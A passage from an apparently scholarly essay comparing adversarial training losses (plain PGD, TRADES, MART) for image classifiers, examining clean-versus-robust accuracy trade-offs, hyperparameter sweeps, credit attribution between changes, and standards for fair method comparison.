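| CIFAR-100, ℓ₂ | −3.75 | +0.88 | −4.92 | +0.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ℓ₂ | −1.75 | +1.43 | −2.89 | +1.32 |

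Plain PGD training has higher clean accuracy and robustness than TRADES in two of the six rows, and neither TRADES nor MART beats it on both measures in any row. MART is less robust than plain PGD training in three rows, by margins too small to matter, but its clean accuracy in those rows is 3.7 to 6.7 points lower. In the other rows, each method is ahead on one measure, so a single point can't show which method's trade-off curve is higher.

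Some papers combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, which sets how much a point of one counts relative to a point of the other. *Failure Cases* reports the plain average, which weights them equally, and the harmonic mean. Near plain PGD training's CIFAR-10 result (82.92% clean, 46.74% robust), one point of robust accuracy changes the harmonic mean as much as $(82.92/46.74)^2 \approx 3.1$ points of clean accuracy. TRADES lost 3.7 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gained, so it ranks below plain PGD training on both scores. It would rank above if one robust point counted as much as four clean points.

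### The curve that β traces

Zhang and colleagues themselves measured part of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy under TRADES, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and PGD-20 as the attack. The last column gives the clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained since the row above.

| β | Clean | PGD-20 | Clean points lost per robust point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | |
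| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 3.0 |

Raising β from 1 to 5 in TRADES increased robustness by 5.96 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.29 points. Each further point of robustness came with a larger loss of clean accuracy than the last. The loss per point is a rough estimate for the final increase in β, because the robustness gain of 0.39 points is little larger than the spread that Zhang and colleagues report at β = 5 (±0.33).

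The loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robustness by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

The measured trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also depends on the test attack. On the WRN-34-10, the network trained with β = 6 was 7.5 points more robust than the one trained with β = 1 under PGD-20, but 2.8 points less robust under an older attack based on the L-BFGS optimiser. The older attack barely reduced either network's accuracy, so the network with the higher clean accuracy scored higher. In a sweep tested only with such an attack, raising β would appear to lower both clean and robust accuracy.

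Raising β eventually stops producing gains. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) tried weights up to 15 for TRADES and MART as baselines for their own method. They used CIFAR-10 and a small ResNet-10 without batch normalisation.

| Weight | TRADES, clean | TRADES, PGD-20 | MART, clean | MART, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.64 | 16.52 | 80.82 | 43.39 |
| 1 | 83.69 | 35.27 | 80.30 | 44.10 |
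| 3 | 80.20 | 42.53 | 78.25 | 45.32 |
| 5 | 78.39 | 44.40 | 76.84 | 46.00 |
| 7 | 76.74 | 45.04 | 75.77 | 46.31 |
| 9 | 75.61 | 45.38 | 75.88 | 46.60 |
| 11 | 74.46 | 44.86 | 74.25 | 46.17 |
| 15 | 72.80 | 44.80 | 72.78 | 46.41 |

Both methods are most robust at a weight of 9. Raising β from 9 to 15 lowered TRADES's clean accuracy by another 2.8 points without improving robustness, and no higher value tried was better than β = 9 on either measure. Robustness may peak at a different weight for other networks. In the *ExGrad* (2026) sweep, raising β from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raised PGD-20 accuracy from 50.23% to 53.12%, a loss of 0.9 clean points per robust point gained. In the *SOAR* sweep, the same change lost 1.6 clean points per robust point gained.

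### A larger radius instead of a new loss

Gowal and colleagues trained plain PGD networks at larger radii and tested them at 8/255. This is the most direct test of whether plain PGD can reach the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as TRADES. The table adds their clean accuracies and the results with extra data. The last row is Gowal and colleagues' variant of TRADES, which uses a cross-entropy attack instead of the KL attack.

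| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| Plain PGD, 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| Plain PGD, 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| TRADES with cross-entropy attack, 8/255 | 83.01 | 52.76 | 89.12 | 58.98 |

Without extra data, plain PGD training at a radius of 9.6/255 is 0.10 points less robust than standard TRADES and 0.86 points more accurate on clean images. The robustness gap is well within the noise, so on this evidence PGD with the larger radius does as well as TRADES.

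With extra data, the larger radius narrows plain PGD training's robustness gap to TRADES from 1.04 points to 0.68, and plain PGD training keeps an advantage of 1.03 points in clean accuracy. Raising the radius from 8/255 to 8.8/255 added 0.31 points of robustness and lost 0.77 points of clean accuracy. The next increase added only 0.05 points of robustness and lost another 0.77 points of clean accuracy. If the gains keep shrinking like this, no larger radius will reach the 59.45% robustness of TRADES, and someone who wants the most robust network will still prefer TRADES.

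The clean accuracies without extra data are too noisy to show how clean accuracy changes with the training radius. They fall by 2.7 points when the radius goes from 8/255 to 8.8/255, then rise by 1.5 points at 9.6/255, although a larger radius should lower them. Ten runs of the plain PGD baseline had a standard deviation of 1.20 points in clean accuracy, about five times the 0.23 points for robust accuracy. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a chance rise of 1.5 points is unsurprising. One likely source of the noise is the checkpoint rule, which selects the epoch with the best robust accuracy regardless of clean accuracy.

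By the same arithmetic, an advantage of 0.86 points for the larger radius could easily be chance. Measuring a difference that small with a standard error half its size would take about 16 runs of each method. Even the 2.1 points that TRADES loses at equal radii are only about 1.7 standard deviations. With extra data, the spread in clean accuracy is only 0.25 points, so the loss of 2.6 points there is too large to be chance.

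The TRADES variant with a cross-entropy attack is evidence against the view that a larger radius can replace the loss. Without extra data, it is 0.95 points more robust than the best plain PGD network in the table, a lead of nearly three standard deviations, and only 0.59 points less accurate on clean images. It also beats standard TRADES on both measures. With extra data, however, its robustness and clean accuracy are both within 0.3 points of those from plain PGD training at 9.6/255. I think these results suggest that the TRADES loss gives a slightly better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy when data are scarce, but the variant was the best of several combinations, so its lead is probably somewhat overstated.

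### Comparisons at equal clean accuracy

*SOAR* reports results for plain PGD training and TRADES at nearly the same clean accuracy. On the same ResNet-10, plain PGD training reached 80.64% clean accuracy and 42.86% under PGD-20, while TRADES with β = 3 reached 80.20% and 42.53%. Ma and colleagues chose β = 9 for their main comparison because it had the highest PGD-20 accuracy. At that value, TRADES appears to beat plain PGD training by 2.5 points under PGD-20, but its clean accuracy is 5.0 points lower. Plain PGD training ran for 200 epochs and TRADES for 120, so the near tie at β = 3 is only suggestive.

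In this comparison, MART beats plain PGD training by 0.2 points on clean images and 0.5 under attack even at a weight of 0.1, where its loss is almost entirely boosted cross-entropy. Wherever the MART and TRADES sweeps overlap in clean accuracy, MART is ahead by roughly 1 to 1.6 points under PGD-20. But PGD-20 overstates MART's robustness relative to TRADES. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered a MART network's accuracy by 2.5 points more than a TRADES network's, which would be enough to erase MART's lead.

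In the TRADES paper, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES at β = 1 had higher clean accuracy and robustness than either of the paper's plain PGD networks. Here too, the lead on both measures disappears when plain PGD training is stopped early. The best plain PGD checkpoint in the MART paper was 1.3 points lower in clean accuracy than that TRADES network but 3.5 points more robust under PGD-20.

In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues also tested TRADES at β = 1, alongside plain PGD training and a "half-half" loss that averages the cross-entropy on clean and attacked images. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

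| Dataset and network | Plain PGD | Half-half | TRADES, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.34 / 40.06 | 87.88 / 40.32 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 89.27 / 44.81 | 87.20 / 49.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 / 23.87 | 60.87 / 19.17 | 60.18 / 23.22 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74 / 25.64 | 63.75 / 22.98 | 61.47 / 21.63 |

In two rows, TRADES and plain PGD training have almost the same clean accuracy, but TRADES is 3.70 points more robust in one and 0.65 points less robust in the other. In the first row, TRADES and the half-half loss have nearly the same clean and robust accuracy, as expected if both just give clean images more weight. In the last row, the half-half loss beats TRADES by more than a point on both measures.

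The 3.70-point lead is the best result for TRADES at equal clean accuracy, and it is far larger than the noise. But the plain PGD baseline looks weak. It reached 46.11%, six points below what Pang and colleagues got from a slightly deeper network with a well-chosen weight decay. Wang and colleagues trained each method from its own public code, so the lead may reflect differences in the default settings.

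### One curve or two

If TRADES and plain PGD training share the same trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy, β only sets the position on that curve, and a practitioner can get the same result by changing another setting, such as the training radius. *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) describes a version of plain PGD training with another such setting, a weight λ that divides the loss between clean and attacked images. Each fixed λ gives one fixed trade-off, and with λ = 1 the model trains on attacked images alone.

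A theorem in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives this view some theoretical support. Suppose both methods measure differences between predictions with a true distance $D$, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Write $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ for the plain PGD objective and $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{TRADES}}$ for the TRADES one. Then for any network and any β ≥ 1,

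$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{PGD}} \le \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{TRADES}} \le (1+2\beta)\,\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{PGD}}.$$

For any one image, the distance from the attacked prediction to the label is at most the distance from the attacked prediction to the clean one plus the distance from the clean prediction to the label, which gives the left side. For the right side, let $m$ be the largest distance from the label that any allowed change can produce. The clean prediction is within $m$ of the label, because leaving the image unchanged is allowed. The clean and attacked predictions are therefore at most $2m$ apart, so the TRADES loss is at most $m + 2\beta m$.

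Driving one objective to zero therefore drives the other to zero. But both stay far from zero for real networks on CIFAR-10, and at β = 6 the two sides of the bound differ by a factor of 13, so different networks could easily minimize the two objectives. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual losses, since neither cross-entropy nor KL divergence is a true distance. It makes a shared curve plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

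Supporters of TRADES can argue that β is a more useful control than the training radius, even if the trade-off curve is the same. Varying β moved clean accuracy smoothly across almost ten points in Zhang and colleagues' sweep, whereas varying the radius in Gowal and colleagues' experiments moved it erratically over a short range. TRADES at its default radius also reached a level of robustness that plain PGD training matched only after a search over radii. Avoiding that search is valuable, particularly on large datasets, where each run takes a lot of compute.

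Computation time offsets some of the saving. Ma and colleagues measured 19 minutes per epoch for plain PGD training on a Wide ResNet, 29 for MART and 39.6 for TRADES. At those speeds, a researcher could train plain PGD networks at two radii in the time it takes to train one TRADES network. The default of β = 6 was also tuned on CIFAR-10, so a new dataset may still require a search over β.

### Changes that move the whole curve

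More training data can improve clean and robust accuracy together, which no value of β does. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that the trade-off on images comes from too little data. People classify both the original and the altered images correctly, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. They also found that plain PGD training reduces clean accuracy less as the training set grows.

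Their simplest example shows how correct extra data can hurt. A linear model has two unknown weights whose true values are 1 and 0, and the training data carry no information about either. Training selects the smallest weights that fit the data, so both are set to 0, which is correct for the second. Adding a correctly labelled point that shows only that the weights sum to 1 changes both to ½, the smallest weights with that sum. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is wrong. The error on ordinary data rises if the inputs' variance along the second direction is more than three times that along the first. Adversarial examples can have the same effect as the added point. Enough further data would correct the mistake.

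Their experiments used a WRN-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images, with a 20-step gradient attack as the test.

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Plain PGD training, extra data | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES, extra data | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Plain PGD training with extra data beats TRADES without it by 7.8 points on clean images and 3.1 points under attack. The first row matches the original figures of Mądry and colleagues, so it is probably a weak baseline, but the comparison between the second and third rows doesn't depend on it. When both losses use extra data, one is again more accurate on clean images and the other under attack.

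Weight decay has a similar but smaller effect. Pang and colleagues made TRADES more robust by raising it, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. A TRADES curve measured at a low weight decay would therefore lie below one measured at a higher value, so curves for two methods are comparable only if both methods use good values for such settings.

### How to compare whole curves

Recent work has begun to compare curves of robust against clean accuracy. *MemLoss* (2025) adds a loss on recycled adversarial examples to TRADES, and varies β from 2.5 to 5 for the combination and from 1.5 to 4 for TRADES alone. The combination was more robust at similar clean accuracy throughout. The same design would work for comparing TRADES with plain PGD training, varying β for TRADES and either the radius or the clean-loss weight λ for plain PGD training. To tune both methods equally, the comparison should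 also search over radii for TRADES, although Gowal and colleagues noticed that larger radii did not help TRADES as they helped plain PGD training.

Robust accuracy has to be measured with a strong attack at every point on the curve, because weak attacks can distort the curve. In *ExGrad*, raising one of the method's own settings to its highest value brought PGD-20 accuracy up to 59.23%, while clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy both fell. A curve drawn with PGD-20 would have wrongly shown robustness rising as clean accuracy fell. A strong attack is also needed at low values of β, where TRADES is most prone to gradient masking.

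Repeated runs matter most for clean accuracy. Training with two losses at five settings each, with five seeds per setting, would produce 50 networks. Fitting a smooth curve through each method's 25 runs would reduce the standard error of the average gap in clean accuracy to about 0.3 points, compared with 1.7 for a pair of single runs. Gowal and colleagues needed about 90 minutes to train each WRN-28-10 on 32 TPU cores, so all 50 would take roughly 75 hours on that hardware, or longer if TRADES trains more slowly.

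## What can be credited to a method

Trade-off curves can show which method to use, but not why one recipe beats another when the loss changed along with other settings. Crediting a gain to a new loss requires a comparison with a network trained with the old loss and everything else the same, and many papers never train that network. Pang and colleagues did, and their four runs, which combine two losses with two weight decays, let readers divide the gain between the change in loss and the change in weight decay.

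### Dividing 5.11 points between two changes

With plain PGD training and a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the WRN-34-10 reached 48.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. With TRADES and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, it reached 53.83%, a gain of 5.11 points. Changing only the loss gave 50.94%, and changing only the weight decay gave 52.19%.

| Order of changes | Credit to the loss | Credit to weight decay |
|---|---|---|
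| Loss first | 2.22 | 2.89 |
| Weight decay first | 1.64 | 3.47 |
| Average | 1.93 | 3.18 |

The order matters because the changes overlap. Separately, the two changes add 2.22 and 3.47 points, which sum to 5.69, but together they add 5.11. Whichever change comes first is credited with the 0.58-point overlap, and averaging over the two orders splits it equally.

Averaging over every possible order gives the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Let $N$ be a set of $n$ changes and $v(S)$ the robust accuracy when researchers make only the changes in $S$. The credit for change $i$ is

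$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The credits always add up to the total gain, and a change that never makes a difference gets no credit. However, researchers must train a network for every combination of changes. Two changes require four networks and five require 32, not counting repeated runs.

Giving each order equal weight is a convention, and it doesn't suit every purpose. Someone who already trains with the better weight decay gains 1.64 points by switching to TRADES, so that is the figure to use when choosing a loss. The average of 1.93 is for dividing credit for a gain that has already happened.

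The loss's share of the credit also depends on how weak the baseline is. At a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, plain PGD training reached only 46.43%, which would leave 7.40 points to divide. The loss's share would then fall below its current 38% unless TRADES added nearly 4 points at that weight decay.

Each of the four scores comes from one network, so the overlap of 0.58 points could be chance. Its standard deviation would be 0.48 points if runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.24, the larger of the two figures that Pang and colleagues measured for TRADES. The wider WRN-34-20 also shows an overlap, though, with the loss adding 2.15 points when it is introduced first and 0.96 when it is introduced last. Averaged over both orders, the credit is about 1.6 points for the loss and 3.6 for weight decay.

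Clean accuracy fell by 2.10 points between the first network and the last, and the same averaging attributes 1.84 of those points to the TRADES loss. TRADES therefore accounts for 38% of the robustness gain but 87% of the drop in clean accuracy, although clean accuracy can vary a lot between runs.

### Dividing the credit within TRADES

The same arithmetic applies to the 1.11-point lead TRADES had in Gowal and colleagues' pipeline. They trained models with every combination of TRADES's two parts, the training loss and the KL attack.

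| Order of changes | Training loss | KL attack | Training loss, extra data | KL attack, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss first | +1.96 | −0.85 | +0.57 | +0.47 |
| KL attack first | +3.38 | −2.27 | +2.56 | −1.52 |
| Average | +2.67 | −1.56 | +1.57 | −0.53 |

These two changes work better together than their separate effects suggest, the opposite of what happened with the loss and weight decay. With extra data, the KL attack hurts when added to the plain loss but helps by 0.47 points when added to the TRADES loss, a gain small enough to be chance. Whether a researcher keeps the attack could therefore depend on which loss they tested it with.

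Ablation studies usually avoid the question by measuring every component as if it were added last, or every component as if it were added first. Removing one component at a time from the finished method does the former. In the weight-decay example, this credits 1.64 points to the loss and 2.89 to weight decay, leaving 0.58 points of the gain unassigned. Adding each component alone to the baseline does the latter, and the credits then add up to 0.58 points more than the whole gain.

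### The loss beside other single changes

Gowal and colleagues also varied many things besides the loss, each time starting from the same WRN-28-10 recipe. The table shows the change in robust accuracy under their strong test.

| Single change | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES in place of plain PGD training | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function, in place of ReLU | +0.80 | +1.13 |
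| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| WRN-34-20 in place of WRN-28-10 | +2.11 | |
| 500,000 extra images | +7.61 | |
| A reselected set of 500,000 images | | +0.71 |
| More of each batch from the extra images (70%, up from 50%) | | +0.95 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it at test time. It takes almost no computation, and without extra data it adds slightly more than TRADES does. The WRN-34-20 adds about twice as much as TRADES, but it has about five times as many parameters as the WRN-28-10.

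The extra images have a much larger effect than anything else. Even small decisions about them matter nearly as much as the choice of loss. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.71 points by using a different classifier to select and label the images. The shape of the network has an effect of similar size. Without extra data, a WRN-46-15 was 0.96 points more robust than a WRN-28-20, which takes roughly as long to train.

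The figures for weight averaging, the activation function and the batch mix are each the best result from several settings, so they are probably a little too high. The TRADES figure in this comparison was not selected this way.

These gains overlap surprisingly little. Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and larger batches on a WRN-34-20 and reached 56.82%. Adding the separate gains to the 50.80% baseline, including 0.88 points for larger batches, predicts 57.11%. The combination kept about 95% of the summed gains, and the shortfall of 0.29 points is well within the noise. All these runs already used early stopping and a good weight decay, which may be why so little overlap remained. We can't tell from the sum how much TRADES still added to the combination without a run of the same final recipe with the plain PGD loss.

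### Flat minima and overlapping gains

One explanation for overlap is that different changes solve the same problem. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) studied how quickly a network's robust loss, its cross-entropy on attacked images, rises when its weights change slightly. The best weights for the training images are rarely the best for test images, but this mismatch does little harm if the loss rises slowly around the trained weights (a "flat" minimum).

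Their main measure for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, w+\nu),\, y\big)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, w),\, y\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights and $\nu$ is a random change of up to half the size of each layer's weights. They attack the image afresh for every altered network, then average over test images. Lower values mean a flatter minimum. Making the change relative to each layer's size matters because rescaling a layer before batch normalisation leaves the predictions alone, and a fixed-size change would make the larger copy look flatter.

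Across their CIFAR-10 models, this measure correlated at 0.85 with robust loss on test images. The table lists some of their ResNet-18 networks with their robust error under AutoAttack.

| Change to plain PGD training | Flatness (lower is flatter) | Robust error, last epoch | Robust error, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 56.7 | 53.4 |
| MART | 0.73 | 61.0 | 54.7 |
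| Strong weight decay | 0.50 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| AutoAugment (stronger image alterations) | 0.49 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| Label noise (random labels for some images) | 0.33 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 60.0 | 53.0 |

TRADES and strong weight decay reach about equally flat minima, and both reduce the error at the last epoch by several points. Stutz and colleagues infer that the popular loss variants work by regularising, which keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. If so, adding a second regulariser should help less when one is already in use.

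Early stopping provides much of the same gain as TRADES and MART. Early-stopped TRADES beats plain PGD training at its last epoch by 9.4 points, close to the 9.6-point lead in the TRADES paper. Switching from PGD to TRADES adds 6.1 points without early stopping but only 1.2 with it. The 4.9-point difference, more than half of the total gain, can be credited to either TRADES or early stopping. Switching to MART adds 1.8 points without early stopping and none with it.

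Stutz and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, so each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The early-stopped differences in the table could be due to chance, though an overlap of 4.9 points is harder to attribute to chance. Weight averaging is an exception to the flatness account, since it was no flatter than the baseline at the last epoch but had the lowest early-stopped error in the table.

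The link between flatness and robustness is a correlation, and it weakens to 0.54 when flatness is measured with the worst weight change an attack can find instead of a random one. The experiments also make only one change at a time, so they suggest that TRADES and weight decay overlap but don't measure the overlap. The direct evidence for it still comes from Pang and colleagues' four runs.

The benefit of weight decay depends on whether training is stopped early. In *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele report that raising weight decay to 0.05, the highest value they tried, lowered the last-epoch error from 62.8% to 58.1% but slightly increased the early-stopped error. This result fits Rice and colleagues' similar search, and it doesn't conflict with Pang and colleagues' gain, which came from correcting a value that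 was too low.

### Taking a complex method apart

Papers often introduce several components together, which makes the credit harder to divide. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out which parts of one such method matter. They started from a simple loss by Elsayed and colleagues that estimates each image's distance from the decision boundary with a single gradient and penalises distances that are too short. DyART, a later method by Xu and colleagues, adds five things to this idea:

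- a burn-in period of ordinary training on clean images;
- an exponential penalty, which concentrates on the correctly classified images nearest the boundary;
- the FAB attack from AutoAttack, which locates the boundary more accurately;
- a "soft" boundary that makes this search cheaper;
- a more accurate gradient of the distance with respect to the network's weights.

Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older and simpler convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy component (APGD-CE) and the full AutoAttack. λ is the weight of the distance penalty.

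| Version | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 25 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 1000 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The network trained with the exponential penalty has essentially no robustness under AutoAttack, although it beats DyART by almost 16 points under APGD-CE, where the penalty seems to be the most valuable part of the method. The penalty's effect also depends on λ. Compared with burn-in alone, it loses 0.9 points at λ = 25 and gains 21.6 at λ = 1000.

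Brooks and colleagues suspect that the more accurate gradient explains DyART's result under AutoAttack. They may be right, but they didn't test the simple loss with only that gradient added, and DyART differs from every simpler version in several ways. Perhaps no component helps until all the others are present, in which case each would add nothing if introduced first and all 33 points if introduced last. The study also has no plain PGD baseline, so it can't show whether DyART's added complexity makes it more robust than the standard method.

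### Three standards of a fair comparison

Researchers disagree about whether to compare two losses under identical settings, with equal tuning budgets, or with each method at its best. The choice makes a visible difference even within Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 results.

| Basis of comparison | Plain PGD | TRADES | TRADES lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decays used by Rice and colleagues | 52.19 | 50.94 | −1.25 |
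| Identical weight decay, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72 | 50.94 | +2.22 |
| Identical weight decay, 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19 | 53.83 | +1.64 |
| Best result among the settings tried | 53.01 | 53.88 | +0.87 |

Giving every method identical settings takes little work and is easy to check. Pan and Yao do this in their benchmark of fast methods, whose stated protocol applies the same weight averaging and strong label smoothing throughout. They argue that these additions can't favour any method because every method gets them. That follows only if the gains from the additions don't overlap with the gains from the methods themselves. In the table, TRADES's lead changes by 0.58 points when both methods switch to the same new weight decay. Label smoothing could similarly affect the comparison for a method whose loss already softens the training targets.

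Equal tuning budgets allow each method to be tested with hyperparameters that suit it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) gave every algorithm 20 random draws of its hyperparameters for each test condition. They repeated the entire study three times with new draws, starting weights and data splits, because a method can win through a lucky search as well as a lucky seed. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

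Giving each loss the same tuning budget takes a lot of compute, because every trial requires adversarial training. Three losses with 20 draws each and three repeats per draw would need 180 networks, or about 11 days of continuous training at Gowal and colleagues' 90 minutes per network. An equal budget also puts a method with more settings at a disadvantage, since the same 20 draws must cover more possibilities. The need to tune β is a real drawback of TRADES because users face the same search, though its supporters might call the equal budget unfair.

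Comparing each method's best result comes closest to showing what a loss can achieve, but nobody knows when the search for the best settings is complete. The best plain PGD result in the table was chosen from at least 13 settings, and the best TRADES result from five. Trying more settings also tends to raise the best score by luck alone. If 20 settings were equally good and runs varied by 0.23 points, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 0.43 points above the average. That is half of TRADES's lead in the last row, so researchers need to choose the winning settings on validation images and then train them again with new seeds.

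### Whether settings are part of a method

Some people think a loss should not be separated from its settings. In a blog post on Pang and colleagues' paper, Li Haoyang (2020) writes that a setting "is probably a part of method", and that fairness should mean comparable resources, such as the same amount of computation. Engineers tune on their own data anyway, so they care about the best result they can get within a budget.

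Li's best example is warm-up. Pang and colleagues found little benefit from it in full PGD training, but Li objects that its proposers intended it for training with few attack steps, which takes less compute. A setting that doesn't help one method can be essential to another, so testing it only on the first would understate its value.

Applying a setting to the baseline as well shows whether its benefit should be credited to the new method. Raising the weight decay helped plain PGD training even more than TRADES, so the higher value isn't specific to TRADES, and presenting its benefit as part of a new loss would be misleading. The weight β is part of TRADES, because plain PGD training has no term for it to multiply. If a setting helps the new method far more than the baseline, a paper should credit the extra benefit to the combination of method and setting.

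The appropriate comparison depends on what a paper claims. A complete training recipe can be compared with other complete recipes that use similar resources, but attributing the gain to a new loss requires a run that uses the old loss and keeps the rest of the new recipe unchanged.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take a middle position, arguing that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The rule is then part of the method, and it determines the values. The choice of rule can change the measured gain. In Pang and colleagues' runs, choosing weight decay by clean accuracy would select 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both losses and give TRADES a lead of 2.22 points. Choosing by robust accuracy would select 5 × 10⁻⁴ and reduce the lead to 1.64 points.

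### Re-evaluations in other fields

Other areas of machine learning have had much the same dispute, such as metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers in the field had reported accuracy more than double that of decade-old methods, but Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) concluded in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* that the real improvements were "marginal at best".

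Musgrave and colleagues found that metric learning papers had changed the network along with the loss. On a dataset of bird photographs, replacing one standard pre-trained network with another raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour was of the same species from 41.1% to 51.1%, before any metric learning. Many papers also chose settings and checkpoints using the test set. When Musgrave and colleagues fixed the network, batch size and image augmentation, and tuned each loss by cross-validation within the training data, most losses performed about equally well.

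Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied domain generalisation, which trains a classifier on several kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests it on a kind it has never seen. Their plain baseline minimises the average error over all training images. On PACS, a standard dataset for the task, it averaged 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best published method. This comparison is unmatched, because they used a ResNet-50 while most earlier work on PACS had used the smaller ResNet-18. The result still shows that published results were a poor guide to how much the algorithms designed for the task contributed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also made a fairer comparison, tuning nine algorithms with equal budgets in a common testbed, and the baseline was still competitive with the best.

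Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimisers for training language models, tuning each one, and found that the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW on models with 1.2 billion parameters. The advantage was larger on smaller models, so a fair comparison at one scale did not establish the advantage at another. Most comparisons of TRADES with plain PGD training use small images and networks, and any advantage they find could also change with larger ones.

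Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers often changed during training, so stopping a comparison early could lead to the wrong conclusion about which was best. The choice of checkpoint matters just as much in adversarial training.

These three cases show that the size of a published gain is weak evidence of how much of it will remain after re-evaluation. The metric-learning papers reported some of the largest improvements of the three fields, and almost none of that improvement remained after careful tuning. The cases can't show how often published gains disappear, because people tend to re-evaluate a field when they already suspect its results.
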